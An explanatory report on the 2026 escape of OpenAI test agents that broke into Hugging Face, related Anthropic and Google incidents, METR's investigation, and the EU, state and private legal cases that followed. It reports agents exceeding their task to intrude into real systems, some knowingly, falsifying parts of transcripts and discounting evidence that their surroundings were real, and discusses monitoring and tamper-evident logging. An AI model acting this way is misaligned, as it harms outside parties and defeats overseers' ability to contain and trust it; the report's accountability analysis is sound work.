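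The researchers couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI told them that its own staff couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out the most direct test of a cause, which is to run the model again with one thing changed. If agents given only solvable tasks had not attacked Hugging Face, for example, that would have been good evidence that the impossible tasks caused the attack. Without such experiments, conclusions about motive depend on what the agents wrote at the time. The experiments remain possible because OpenAI encrypted the model rather than deleting it.

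Some of the facts don't depend on OpenAI's records. Hugging Face had its own log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, and it reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. OpenAI's account of what happened inside its own network has no such outside check.

### When an AI model reads the evidence

Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so a single transcript could be as long as dozens of novels. The reviewers could not read them all in that time, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the reviewers then checked selected passages by hand.

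The results were uneven. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. Another agent, asked to review that case, suggested that the first description might have made the act sound too worrying. Wijk and colleagues feared that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which would make the attackers' reasoning look better than it was.

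GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigation used copies of the model to analyze what other copies had done wrong. The researchers saw no specific case of lying in the analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported their warning that this dependence could weaken the investigation. The researchers defended the choice on the grounds that nobody could have done similar work by hand in the time they had.

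That defence is fair but limited, and the problem weakens some findings more than others. Claims about why an agent joined an attack deserve more doubt than counts of messages on a board, because inferring a motive takes much more judgement.

Using a different model to read the transcripts would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest. Hugging Face had shown that this was possible, though it switched models for a practical reason. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack because their safety filters did not distinguish defenders from attackers, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. METR's team ran into similar filters at OpenAI, which then gave them a version without the filters. An investigator whom the company did not want there could not count on getting such a version. Running an open model on OpenAI's premises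 would have kept the transcripts confidential without relying on one of the attackers to read them.

Investigators could also measure how reliably their AI model reads transcripts. They could insert a few invented incidents into copies of the transcripts and count how many the model reports, or have two unrelated models read the same transcripts and have a person review every disagreement. Neither method catches everything, but a model with a known error rate is much easier to defend in court.

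### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics objected that no other industry would call the arrangement independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the data and computing, and could remove non-public facts from the result. The access was voluntary, as Platformer described it, so OpenAI could decline to invite anyone next time if it disliked the findings.

Wijk and colleagues concede much of this. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive conclusions and think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent".

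Their report includes details that a captured investigator would probably have left out, such as the number of agents involved and how many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) was disappointed by OpenAI's own report, which he thought left most of the important questions unanswered, and found the outside report far more revealing. Both reports covered the same events and came out on the same day, so the comparison is decent evidence that the outside investigators added something.

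The critics are right about the terms of the agreement, though, and those terms matter more for accountability than the researchers' honesty. Even if METR softened no findings, the agreement kept it away from OpenAI's safeguards and from the staff who let the tests continue, the subjects on which the company is most likely to have to defend itself. The exercise is a good precedent for studying why agents misbehave, but it would be a bad one if officials accepted it as a substitute for asking what the company did.

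OpenAI's technical report mentions other outside experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security firm CrowdStrike. Legal privilege may cover their work, so officials may never see the notes behind the findings OpenAI chose to publish.

### Anthropic's account of its own incidents

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

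In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic faulted its models' behavior as well as its engineers' mistake. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but that finding does not cover a further incident that UK government testers reported.

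Courts have long given more weight to statements that hurt the person making them, and it is useful to read company disclosures the same way. Anthropic could have blamed everything on the configuration mistake, so its harsher verdict on the models is fairly believable. Its finding about concealment favours the company and is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because doing so requires the full transcripts. In *Regarding Hugging Face, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, the blogger Jacen (2026) began a comparison of the two companies' July disclosures with the words "Assuming OpenAI and Anthropic are telling the truth". Readers can rely on that assumption a little less for OpenAI's agents because of the METR team's report.

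### What a sound procedure would need

Evidence is easiest to lose in the first few days, because a security team has to shut the attacker out quickly and usually does so by wiping and rebuilding the affected machines. OpenAI's staff began doing this on 20 July. Two weeks later, the attorneys general wrote to ask the company to preserve eleven kinds of evidence, including material on earlier intrusions and on any concerns that staff had raised about safeguards. They warned that a court could punish OpenAI for failing to keep it. Their letter was only a request, but some of the same states went further, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August.

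A binding duty to preserve evidence should begin as soon as an incident occurs, without waiting for a letter. This need not slow defenders much, because they can copy a machine's storage before wiping it. OpenAI did something like this on 5 July, when it preserved the storage of the compromised service. The later rebuild cleared the earlier message board from the live system, so the preserved storage may be the only complete record of what agents wrote before the July attack. Almost all of the METR team's data dates from 7 July or later. The duty should also cover the model, which the company could keep encrypted until an investigator can run it in isolation.

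Preserved records are of limited use if someone could have changed them before they were preserved. In a tamper-evident log, a program calculates a short digital fingerprint of each entry combined with the fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an old entry therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider every few minutes, neither its staff nor its agents can rewrite earlier entries without being caught. The company can share these fingerprints without revealing what the entries contain.

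The method proves that nobody altered an entry after the program recorded it, but a false entry also gets a valid fingerprint. The program therefore has to run on a separate system that has its own clock and that the agents cannot reach. Such a system would also have spared the METR team from estimating when events happened.

Keeping a copy of the logs outside the company would deal with selective disclosure. After a serious incident, the developer would give a complete, encrypted copy to a regulator or another trusted holder, and investigators would run their own searches. The logs would be easy to store. If each of the 1,300 transcripts ran to ten million tokens, the set would take up about 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Confidentiality is a more serious objection, since the logs contain trade secrets and perhaps usable attack techniques. The holder could keep the copy sealed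 until an authorised investigation began, and then let investigators read it only on secure machines.

Someone other than the developer should also decide what the investigation covers. In late July, METR had proposed a much broader inquiry than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. Other industries give such work to permanent accident investigation boards.

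On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised letting it run. An investigator free to choose the questions would probably have spent more time on that day and less on the agents. Someone should have asked them what they knew, whom they told and who had the authority to stop the test, but none of the seven questions covered this.

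## From evidence to a finding of breach

The on-call team's advice on 27 June to let the hacking test run looks bad for OpenAI, but it does not by itself establish a breach. An authority would have to show that a law covered the test, that the law imposed a duty which OpenAI violated, that OpenAI rather than someone else owed the duty, and that the evidence is strong enough. OpenAI can avoid a finding of breach by defeating any one of these points. By early December, neither the European Commission nor the states suing OpenAI had established all four.

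### Does the AI Act reach into the laboratory?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption lets companies experiment without first meeting the rules for a product that may never exist. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the exemption seems to apply.

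Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as product legislation (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Its duties depend on a product reaching the market. If a prototype car rolled out of a factory and hit a parked van, the manufacturer would surely be held responsible, but probably not under the rules on selling cars.

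The Commission has given journalists several replies:

- An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.
- The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that a developer's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market. It will judge each incident separately.
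- It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, runs from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

The argument from effects has little basis in the Act's text. The exemption depends on what the developer has done with the model, not on where the damage occurs. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines this as a planned, temporary trial outside the laboratory, so an accident doesn't qualify. The Commission would have to argue from the Act's purpose, saying that legislators exempted laboratories because they assumed experiments would stay inside them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute makes this argument to MLex, saying the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent at large. EU courts often interpret laws by their purpose, but they are more careful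 when the result is a fine, because a company has a right to know in advance what the law punishes.

The argument from internal use has more support in the text but may not fit the facts. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act applies once a developer deploys a system, even if only internally, and reads Article 2(8) as confirming this. That reading would help the Commission if OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for their ordinary work in July. If they had only trained and tested it, the same reading would leave the tests exempt. The AI Office can find out which is true by asking what else OpenAI used the model for.

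A breach may be easier to establish for GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model behind about 5% of the agents involved. If it was already on the European market in July, OpenAI was not testing it "prior to" its release, so the exemption, on its plain wording, doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that the test version, which lacked some of the usual safeguards, was a different model from the one on sale. But that argument would make it harder for OpenAI to present its test results as evidence about the product.

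The Commission may already have taken a position on how the Act applies to testing. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required about an incident in May, in which models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Act could require that report only if it covers the incident, so if the Commission maintains that the report was due, it will have to defend a narrow reading of the exemption.

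Timing is also a difficulty, because the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in. OpenAI could argue that a fine for its conduct in July would punish it retroactively. The Commission could avoid much of this argument by focusing on failures that continued into August, such as leaving an inadequate risk assessment uncorrected.

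Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case is "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to publish its interpretation, and would update the Act if the exemption turns out to be broad. He is right that clarity is needed. A developer running a hazardous test today can't be sure whether it must report an escape, and a company in doubt has an incentive to choose the interpretation that doesn't require a report.

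The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information from both companies and was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A case on that basis could succeed without proof that the escaped agents were a product, but the Commission would still have to overcome Article 2(8).

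### Finding a duty that OpenAI broke

If the Act applies, the Commission can judge OpenAI and Anthropic against the fairly precise commitments they made by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests in Soares's article that officials check whether the companies kept them. Signatories promise to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when risks become unacceptable. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July. If the first event counts as a serious incident, officials can ask OpenAI for any reassessment it made before resuming the tests. Departing from the Code doesn't automatically breach the Act, since a developer may comply by other means, but the developer then has to explain those means.

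California has the opposite problem. Its unfair competition law covers all business practices and has no exemption for research, so the state can easily apply it to OpenAI's research. But the law doesn't specify how to test an AI model, so the state has to establish a duty before it can prove a breach.

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The complaint's title page cites two old laws. The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law lets officials ask a court to stop an activity that endangers or disturbs a whole community.

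The state's clearest claim is that OpenAI's conduct did not match its public statements. It alleges that the company assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in "sandboxes", isolated environments strong enough to contain them. According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had got out, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a more specific allegation, that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring called for by its published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

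California has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a customer relied on them. It also has to identify the facts that made each statement untrue or misleading. OpenAI can point out that its monitoring partly worked, because staff noticed the agents in late May and again in June. A court might also find the word "robust" too vague to be false. A specific promise, such as continuous monitoring of every test, would be much easier to disprove.

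The state also objects that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a developer can't measure the full hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack, and an evaluator who left the safeguards on might wrongly declare the model harmless. The better criticism is that OpenAI removed the safeguards without making sure that the test environment could contain the models without them.

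### Can a computer test be a public nuisance?

Public nuisance law developed to deal with problems such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. To use it against OpenAI, California has to show that the company's testing substantially and unreasonably interfered with the rights of a considerable number of people. Because Hugging Face was a single company and the harm to it was limited, the state relies on the danger to everyone else. It lists other incidents involving code databases, informational websites and a foreign government's health records, and says that any computer connected to the internet could be at risk. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, the California Attorney General objects that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments.

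An earlier California case shows what the state may have to prove. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to deal with lead paint in homes. The companies had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Knowledge is therefore likely to matter here too, which helps explain why California alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". California also uses OpenAI's reputation for caution against it, since the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

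OpenAI's public defence is that California has singled it out. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit concerned "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company takes misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) seriously and has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. Other developers have had similar incidents. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

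This defence could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry. It doesn't excuse the company, because a whole industry can be careless. It may also hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, because a company that calls a danger well known has more trouble claiming that it was surprised. Much depends on when the other laboratories identified the problem. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented in July, as City & State PA (2026) reported, and most of the similar disclosures came later, so the observations OpenAI's own staff made in May and June are much better evidence of what it should have known beforehand.

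### Why California did not lead with SB 53

The title page of the complaint doesn't mention SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. This is surprising because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and California alleges that OpenAI didn't. Several features of the law probably made it a less attractive basis for the complaint.

SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, and the July attack injured nobody. OpenAI would certainly quote the state official who had already told legislators that the attack fell below the threshold for an incident report. A claim under SB 53 could also become a dispute over what the framework means. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaking the law, the company told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" and blamed ambiguous wording. In a deception case, by contrast, the state can ask how the public would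 have understood the same wording.

The remedies differ too. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, whereas the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models. A state may still be able to rely on SB 53 without listing it on the title page, because the "unlawful" branch of the unfair competition law lets a state base its claim on the breach of another statute.

California wants an injunction, an order to remove the nuisance, the surrender of improper gains, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire. The injunction may matter most because only a court can lift it, whereas a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

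A court order governing how a developer tests its AI will be difficult to write. An order to "test safely" would be too vague to enforce, and a judge has no training in how to contain an AI agent. The court could instead require specific measures, such as a physical barrier between hacking tests and the internet, or appoint a technical expert to check compliance. Specific measures can go out of date quickly, so the order would need a procedure for revising them.

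### Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI five months before California did. Florida's case concerns ChatGPT as millions of people use it, though some of its legal theories are similar to California's, and Barmann calls the two suits similar. Florida alleges that the chatbot encouraged suicide among vulnerable people, helped mass shooters and made children dependent on it, while OpenAI advertised it as safe and reliable.

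| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 16 November 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| Main conduct | Testing unreleased models; statements about safeguards | Designing and marketing ChatGPT |
| Defendants | Two OpenAI entities | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, the chief executive |
| Legal claims | Unfair competition; public nuisance | Deceptive and unfair trade practices; negligence; product liability; fraudulent misrepresentation; public nuisance |
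| Penalty sought per violation | $2,500 for each defendant | Up to $10,000 |

The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the suit makes ten claims, four of them for deceptive or unfair trade practices. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Florida also wants damages and the surrender of profits. If the state can't prove that OpenAI was negligent, it may still win on another claim, such as strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. But for that claim, it would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product.

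Florida can prove some of its case without OpenAI's help. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state makes its allegations about OpenAI's public statements from its own knowledge, and all others on information and belief. It cites advertisements in which ChatGPT gives health advice and helps run a farm, and complains that they don't mention that the chatbot makes mistakes. Anyone can check this by watching them. OpenAI could point to the small notice inside ChatGPT that tells users it can be wrong, and a court would then have to decide whether that notice corrects the impression the advertisements leave.

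Proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death or shooting is much harder, because the person may have had many other reasons for acting. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment when Florida sued.

A chief executive isn't automatically liable for everything his company does, so the claim against Altman requires evidence about him personally. Florida therefore alleges that he directed ChatGPT's safety policies, chose which features to release, and took part in or approved the deceptive conduct. Public interviews won't be enough to prove this, so the state will need emails, meeting notes or testimony showing what Altman knew about a danger when he approved a feature. His lawyers can argue that approving a feature is different from approving a false statement about it.

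California's suit doesn't name any executives, but it includes "Does 1–100", placeholders that let the state add defendants later if the evidence shows who else was responsible.

### Who broke the duty when several companies built the system?

Responsibility for the July attack is unusually easy to trace because OpenAI trained the models, ran the test and operated the computers from which the agents escaped. It could try to blame the makers of ExploitGym, since many of their tasks had no intended solution, but OpenAI chose the test and the environment in which it ran. It will also struggle to blame the agents. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending harm cases by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Someone still has to identify the right legal entity within OpenAI. Florida names five OpenAI entities and gives each a role,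 such as owning the technology or managing subscriptions, presumably so that none can avoid responsibility by blaming another.

The case of the rejected job applicant is more typical. Suppose that in 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a software firm adapts a developer's general-purpose model into a new tool that ranks applicants. As the tool's provider, the firm must test and document it and manage its risks, while the developer remains responsible for the model.

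Adapting a model can also make the software firm the provider of a general-purpose model, but this rarely happens. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the developer trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, the firm would have to use more than 10^26 to modify it. Training the model further on a few years of hiring decisions might take 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of that. Almost all firms that build on a model therefore stay responsible for their own systems, while the developer keeps the duties for the underlying model.

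This division makes sense until somebody has to explain why the tool ranked a woman below less qualified men. The bias may come from the hiring decisions, which the firm can inspect, or from the original training data, which it has probably never seen. The Act requires the developer to tell firms that build on its model about the model's abilities and limits. A general description of the training data will help the firm use the model sensibly, but it won't explain why the tool ranked this woman where it did.

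An employer can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 of the Act without meaning to. This happens if, for example, its personnel department buys an ordinary AI office assistant and instructs it to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk purpose. The employer must then document and test software that it has no technical means of examining. The assistant's maker must normally cooperate and hand over the necessary information, but not if it clearly stated that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of service can be enough to let the maker withhold that information, even though the employer must still document and test the system.

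An authority could still punish the employer, which ignored the terms and deployed a tool it couldn't check. That may be fair, but it wouldn't fix a defect in the underlying model that affects thousands of other employers. The Act provides a partial remedy. A company that builds a system on another developer's model can complain to the AI Office about that developer, and the Office can then demand evidence that the company could never have obtained itself. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, if such a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the European Commission must let the complainant give its views before deciding to close them. The rejected applicant can't use this route, but she can complain to a national authority, which may have to ask the AI Office for help getting information about the model.

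### How strong the evidence has to be

California and Florida generally have to show that their allegations are more likely true than not. This ordinary civil standard is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. A judge will probably decide California's case without a jury, because the state's highest court has held that defendants have no right to one in government suits under the unfair competition law.

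The form of the evidence also affects how California can use it in court. The state can use OpenAI's own reports against it, along with its admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times. The report by METR's team is hearsay, a statement made outside court, so the state would normally have to call the researchers to testify or produce the transcripts they read. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that pictures and data from a red-light camera were not hearsay, because no person had made a statement. A judge could treat an automatic log of an agent's actions the same way. The agents' written reasoning is harder to classify, and since agents falsified parts of some transcripts, OpenAI could dispute what any one transcript proves.

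EU procedure has fewer rules about the form of evidence. The Commission may use almost any material, and the courts judge how credible it is. Regulation 2026/1755 sets no general standard of proof. In competition cases, EU courts have required precise and consistent evidence and given companies the benefit of the doubt, and they would probably do the same here. The regulation allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage, for instance to people's health, and a "prima facie" finding of a breach. Such a finding means that the evidence points to a breach before the company has fully answered it.

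An authority has to prove more to establish a breach of some duties than of others. It is much easier to show that a developer skipped a required test than that its safeguards were inadequate, so authorities will be tempted to bring cases about missing documents. Such cases are worth winning, but a company can correct its paperwork without changing the dangerous practice.

### How a developer can defend itself in Brussels

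In California, the attorney general accuses OpenAI and an independent judge decides. In the EU, the Commission investigates, accuses and decides. The company can then challenge the decision in court, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Because judges get involved only after the Commission has decided, the company's rights during the Commission's procedure matter a great deal.

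Before the Commission can impose a fine, it must send the company preliminary findings, which set out the suspected breaches and the evidence for them. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for more time if it gives good reasons. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. Companies get at least 14 days to reply under the EU's Digital Services Act and four weeks in competition cases. Competition rules also give them a right to an oral hearing, but Regulation 2026/1755 does not.

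A reply may fill 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or very roughly 40,000 words, and annexes containing only evidence don't count towards the limit. That is enough for most arguments, but the deadline is a more serious constraint. OpenAI already knows its own records, but it can't see the Commission's file until it has received the preliminary findings. If the case relied on months of model testing by outside experts, OpenAI's experts might have three weeks to find a mistake in that testing. The Commission should then readily grant an extension, because a court could annul its decision if the company had no proper chance to respond to the findings.

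The company receives every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. Normally only its outside lawyers and technical experts see the full file. This may cause trouble in a technical case, because the engineer who built the system is often the person best able to explain an odd log entry, and the lawyers may be unable to show it to her. The lawyers have one week after gaining access to ask for a version that the company itself can read, or for permission to involve more experts.

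Even they cannot see some material, including the internal documents of the Commission and the Scientific Panel. A developer may therefore never read the panel's private discussion of the risk that led to an investigation. This is acceptable as long as the Commission proves the breach with evidence the company can see. The regulation lets the Commission disclose internal material when it needs it to prove an infringement.

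If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. It can reopen them if the developer breaks a binding commitment, if the risks from the model change significantly, or if the decision relied on misleading information, for example because the developer hid a test log.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, though this period can be extended. For conduct that ended in July 2026, it would run out in July 2031. If the Commission opened proceedings in January 2027, a new five-year period would run until January 2032. Further steps could extend the period again, but normally not beyond July 2036. For a continuing failure, the period starts only when the failure stops. It also pauses while the EU's courts review the Commission's decision, so a developer can't escape a fine by keeping the case in court until the deadline passes. Once a fine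 becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and each step it takes to enforce payment restarts that period.

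## Private lawsuits and insurance

People harmed by an AI system can sue without waiting for the European Commission or an attorney general to act. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, less than five months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself following long conversations with ChatGPT. A court can order a company to hand over its records and to pay for harm. But plaintiffs have to find lawyers willing to take the case, can drop it whenever they like, and have no duty to tell the public what they find.

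### A US lawsuit from complaint to trial

A case begins with a complaint, which sets out what the plaintiff says happened and which laws they say the defendant broke. The public can usually read it immediately, before its claims have been tested. The Raines could quote their son's conversations because they had found them on his phone, but they could only allege what happened on OpenAI's side. Fortune (2025) reported their claim that the company's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

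The company can then ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would entitle the plaintiff to a legal remedy. The public learns how a court interprets the law but gets no new evidence. An important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. If the judge had accepted the company's free-speech argument, the case could have ended before Garcia's lawyers saw most of the company's documents.

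Discovery gives a private plaintiff powers similar to a regulator's. Each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers can question witnesses under oath. Most of this happens out of public view, because judges usually let companies mark documents confidential. The public sees a document only if it enters the open court file or a judge quotes it.

Other lawsuits against OpenAI show that discovery can bring internal evidence to light, even when the plaintiff loses. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that a judge in a copyright case ordered the company to give authors and publishers internal Slack messages and emails about its training data. She found that most of the documents did not qualify as legal advice. In Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure, a pre-trial ruling quoted a private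 note by co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. AI Fire's *OpenAI Wins Lawsuit Against Musk* reports that OpenAI later won the case, but the note remained public.

In Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the Raines' lawyers said they expected to submit evidence that OpenAI's own safety team had objected to the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The Raines also accuse OpenAI of twice changing its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, so that ChatGPT would continue conversations about self-harm. This argument needed no discovery because the Model Spec is public.

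In early 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' suit with similar ones and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). MLex counts 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. Grouping lets the families share discovery instead of each seeking the same documents. The Raines' case was still in the group in June, when The Volokh Conspiracy published the order in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

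Most civil cases that get this far end in a settlement. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The terms are undisclosed, but the complaint and the judge's ruling remain public. Two months before the settlement, Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats, so the litigation may have influenced the company before it paid anything.

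The settlement cancelled the trial that the court had planned for November 2026. The public lost the chance to hear the founders questioned about what they knew, to see the internal documents Garcia's lawyers would have used, and to learn whether a jury thought the chatbot had caused the death. No appeal court will review the ruling on speech in her case, and other judges do not have to follow it. A grieving parent is not wrong to settle, but the person deciding whether the evidence becomes public has good private reasons to avoid a trial.

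### Hugging Face chose not to sue

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff after the July attack, but it did not sue OpenAI. Instead, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). A lawsuit could have forced OpenAI to hand over the records, but it would have taken much longer than a voluntary agreement and meant a public fight with a major AI company.

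A New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. It does not ask for damages. Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST has to show that it was itself harmed. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but OpenAI can dispute whether the attack forced LASST to spend anything.

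LASST's main claim rests on California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone else to. Proving knowledge may be the hardest part. California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI removes one defence, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI's staff knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that the company knew its agents were out of control before the attack. OpenAI can answer that knowing in June that agents sometimes escape doesn't mean it knew in July that they were inside Hugging Face. The company calls the suit "completely without merit".

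The complaint quotes OpenAI's own account of the test and repeats figures METR's team published about the number of agents. OpenAI therefore helped the plaintiff sue it by publishing its account and inviting outsiders in.

### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the company owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to take such care, and that this failure caused harm the law compensates. Internal records matter a great deal because they show what the company knew and what it decided to do about it. A log showing that a developer skipped a planned safety test would be good evidence of carelessness, but the plaintiff would still have to show that skipping the test caused her injury.

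Under strict product liability, a plaintiff can win without proving that the company was careless. The plaintiff must show that the product's design was defective, or that the company failed to warn of a danger, and that this caused the injury. But *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes a widely used summary of US law that describes a product as "tangible personal property". This description is why companies argue that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech, and why the ruling in Garcia's case mattered.

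California law treats a product's design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This test suits the Raines, who can point to a safer design that OpenAI already had. Their complaint says that OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

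### Why causation is hard to prove

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one dangerous answer doesn't show that a particular design choice caused it. Experts could test whether it did by replaying the conversation many times on a preserved copy of the model, with and without a safeguard that the company had rejected. Suppose the model gives 60 dangerous answers in 1,000 replays without the safeguard and 6 in 1,000 with it. There is then roughly a 90% chance that the safeguard would have prevented the answer the user received, and a civil court requires only a probability above 50%.

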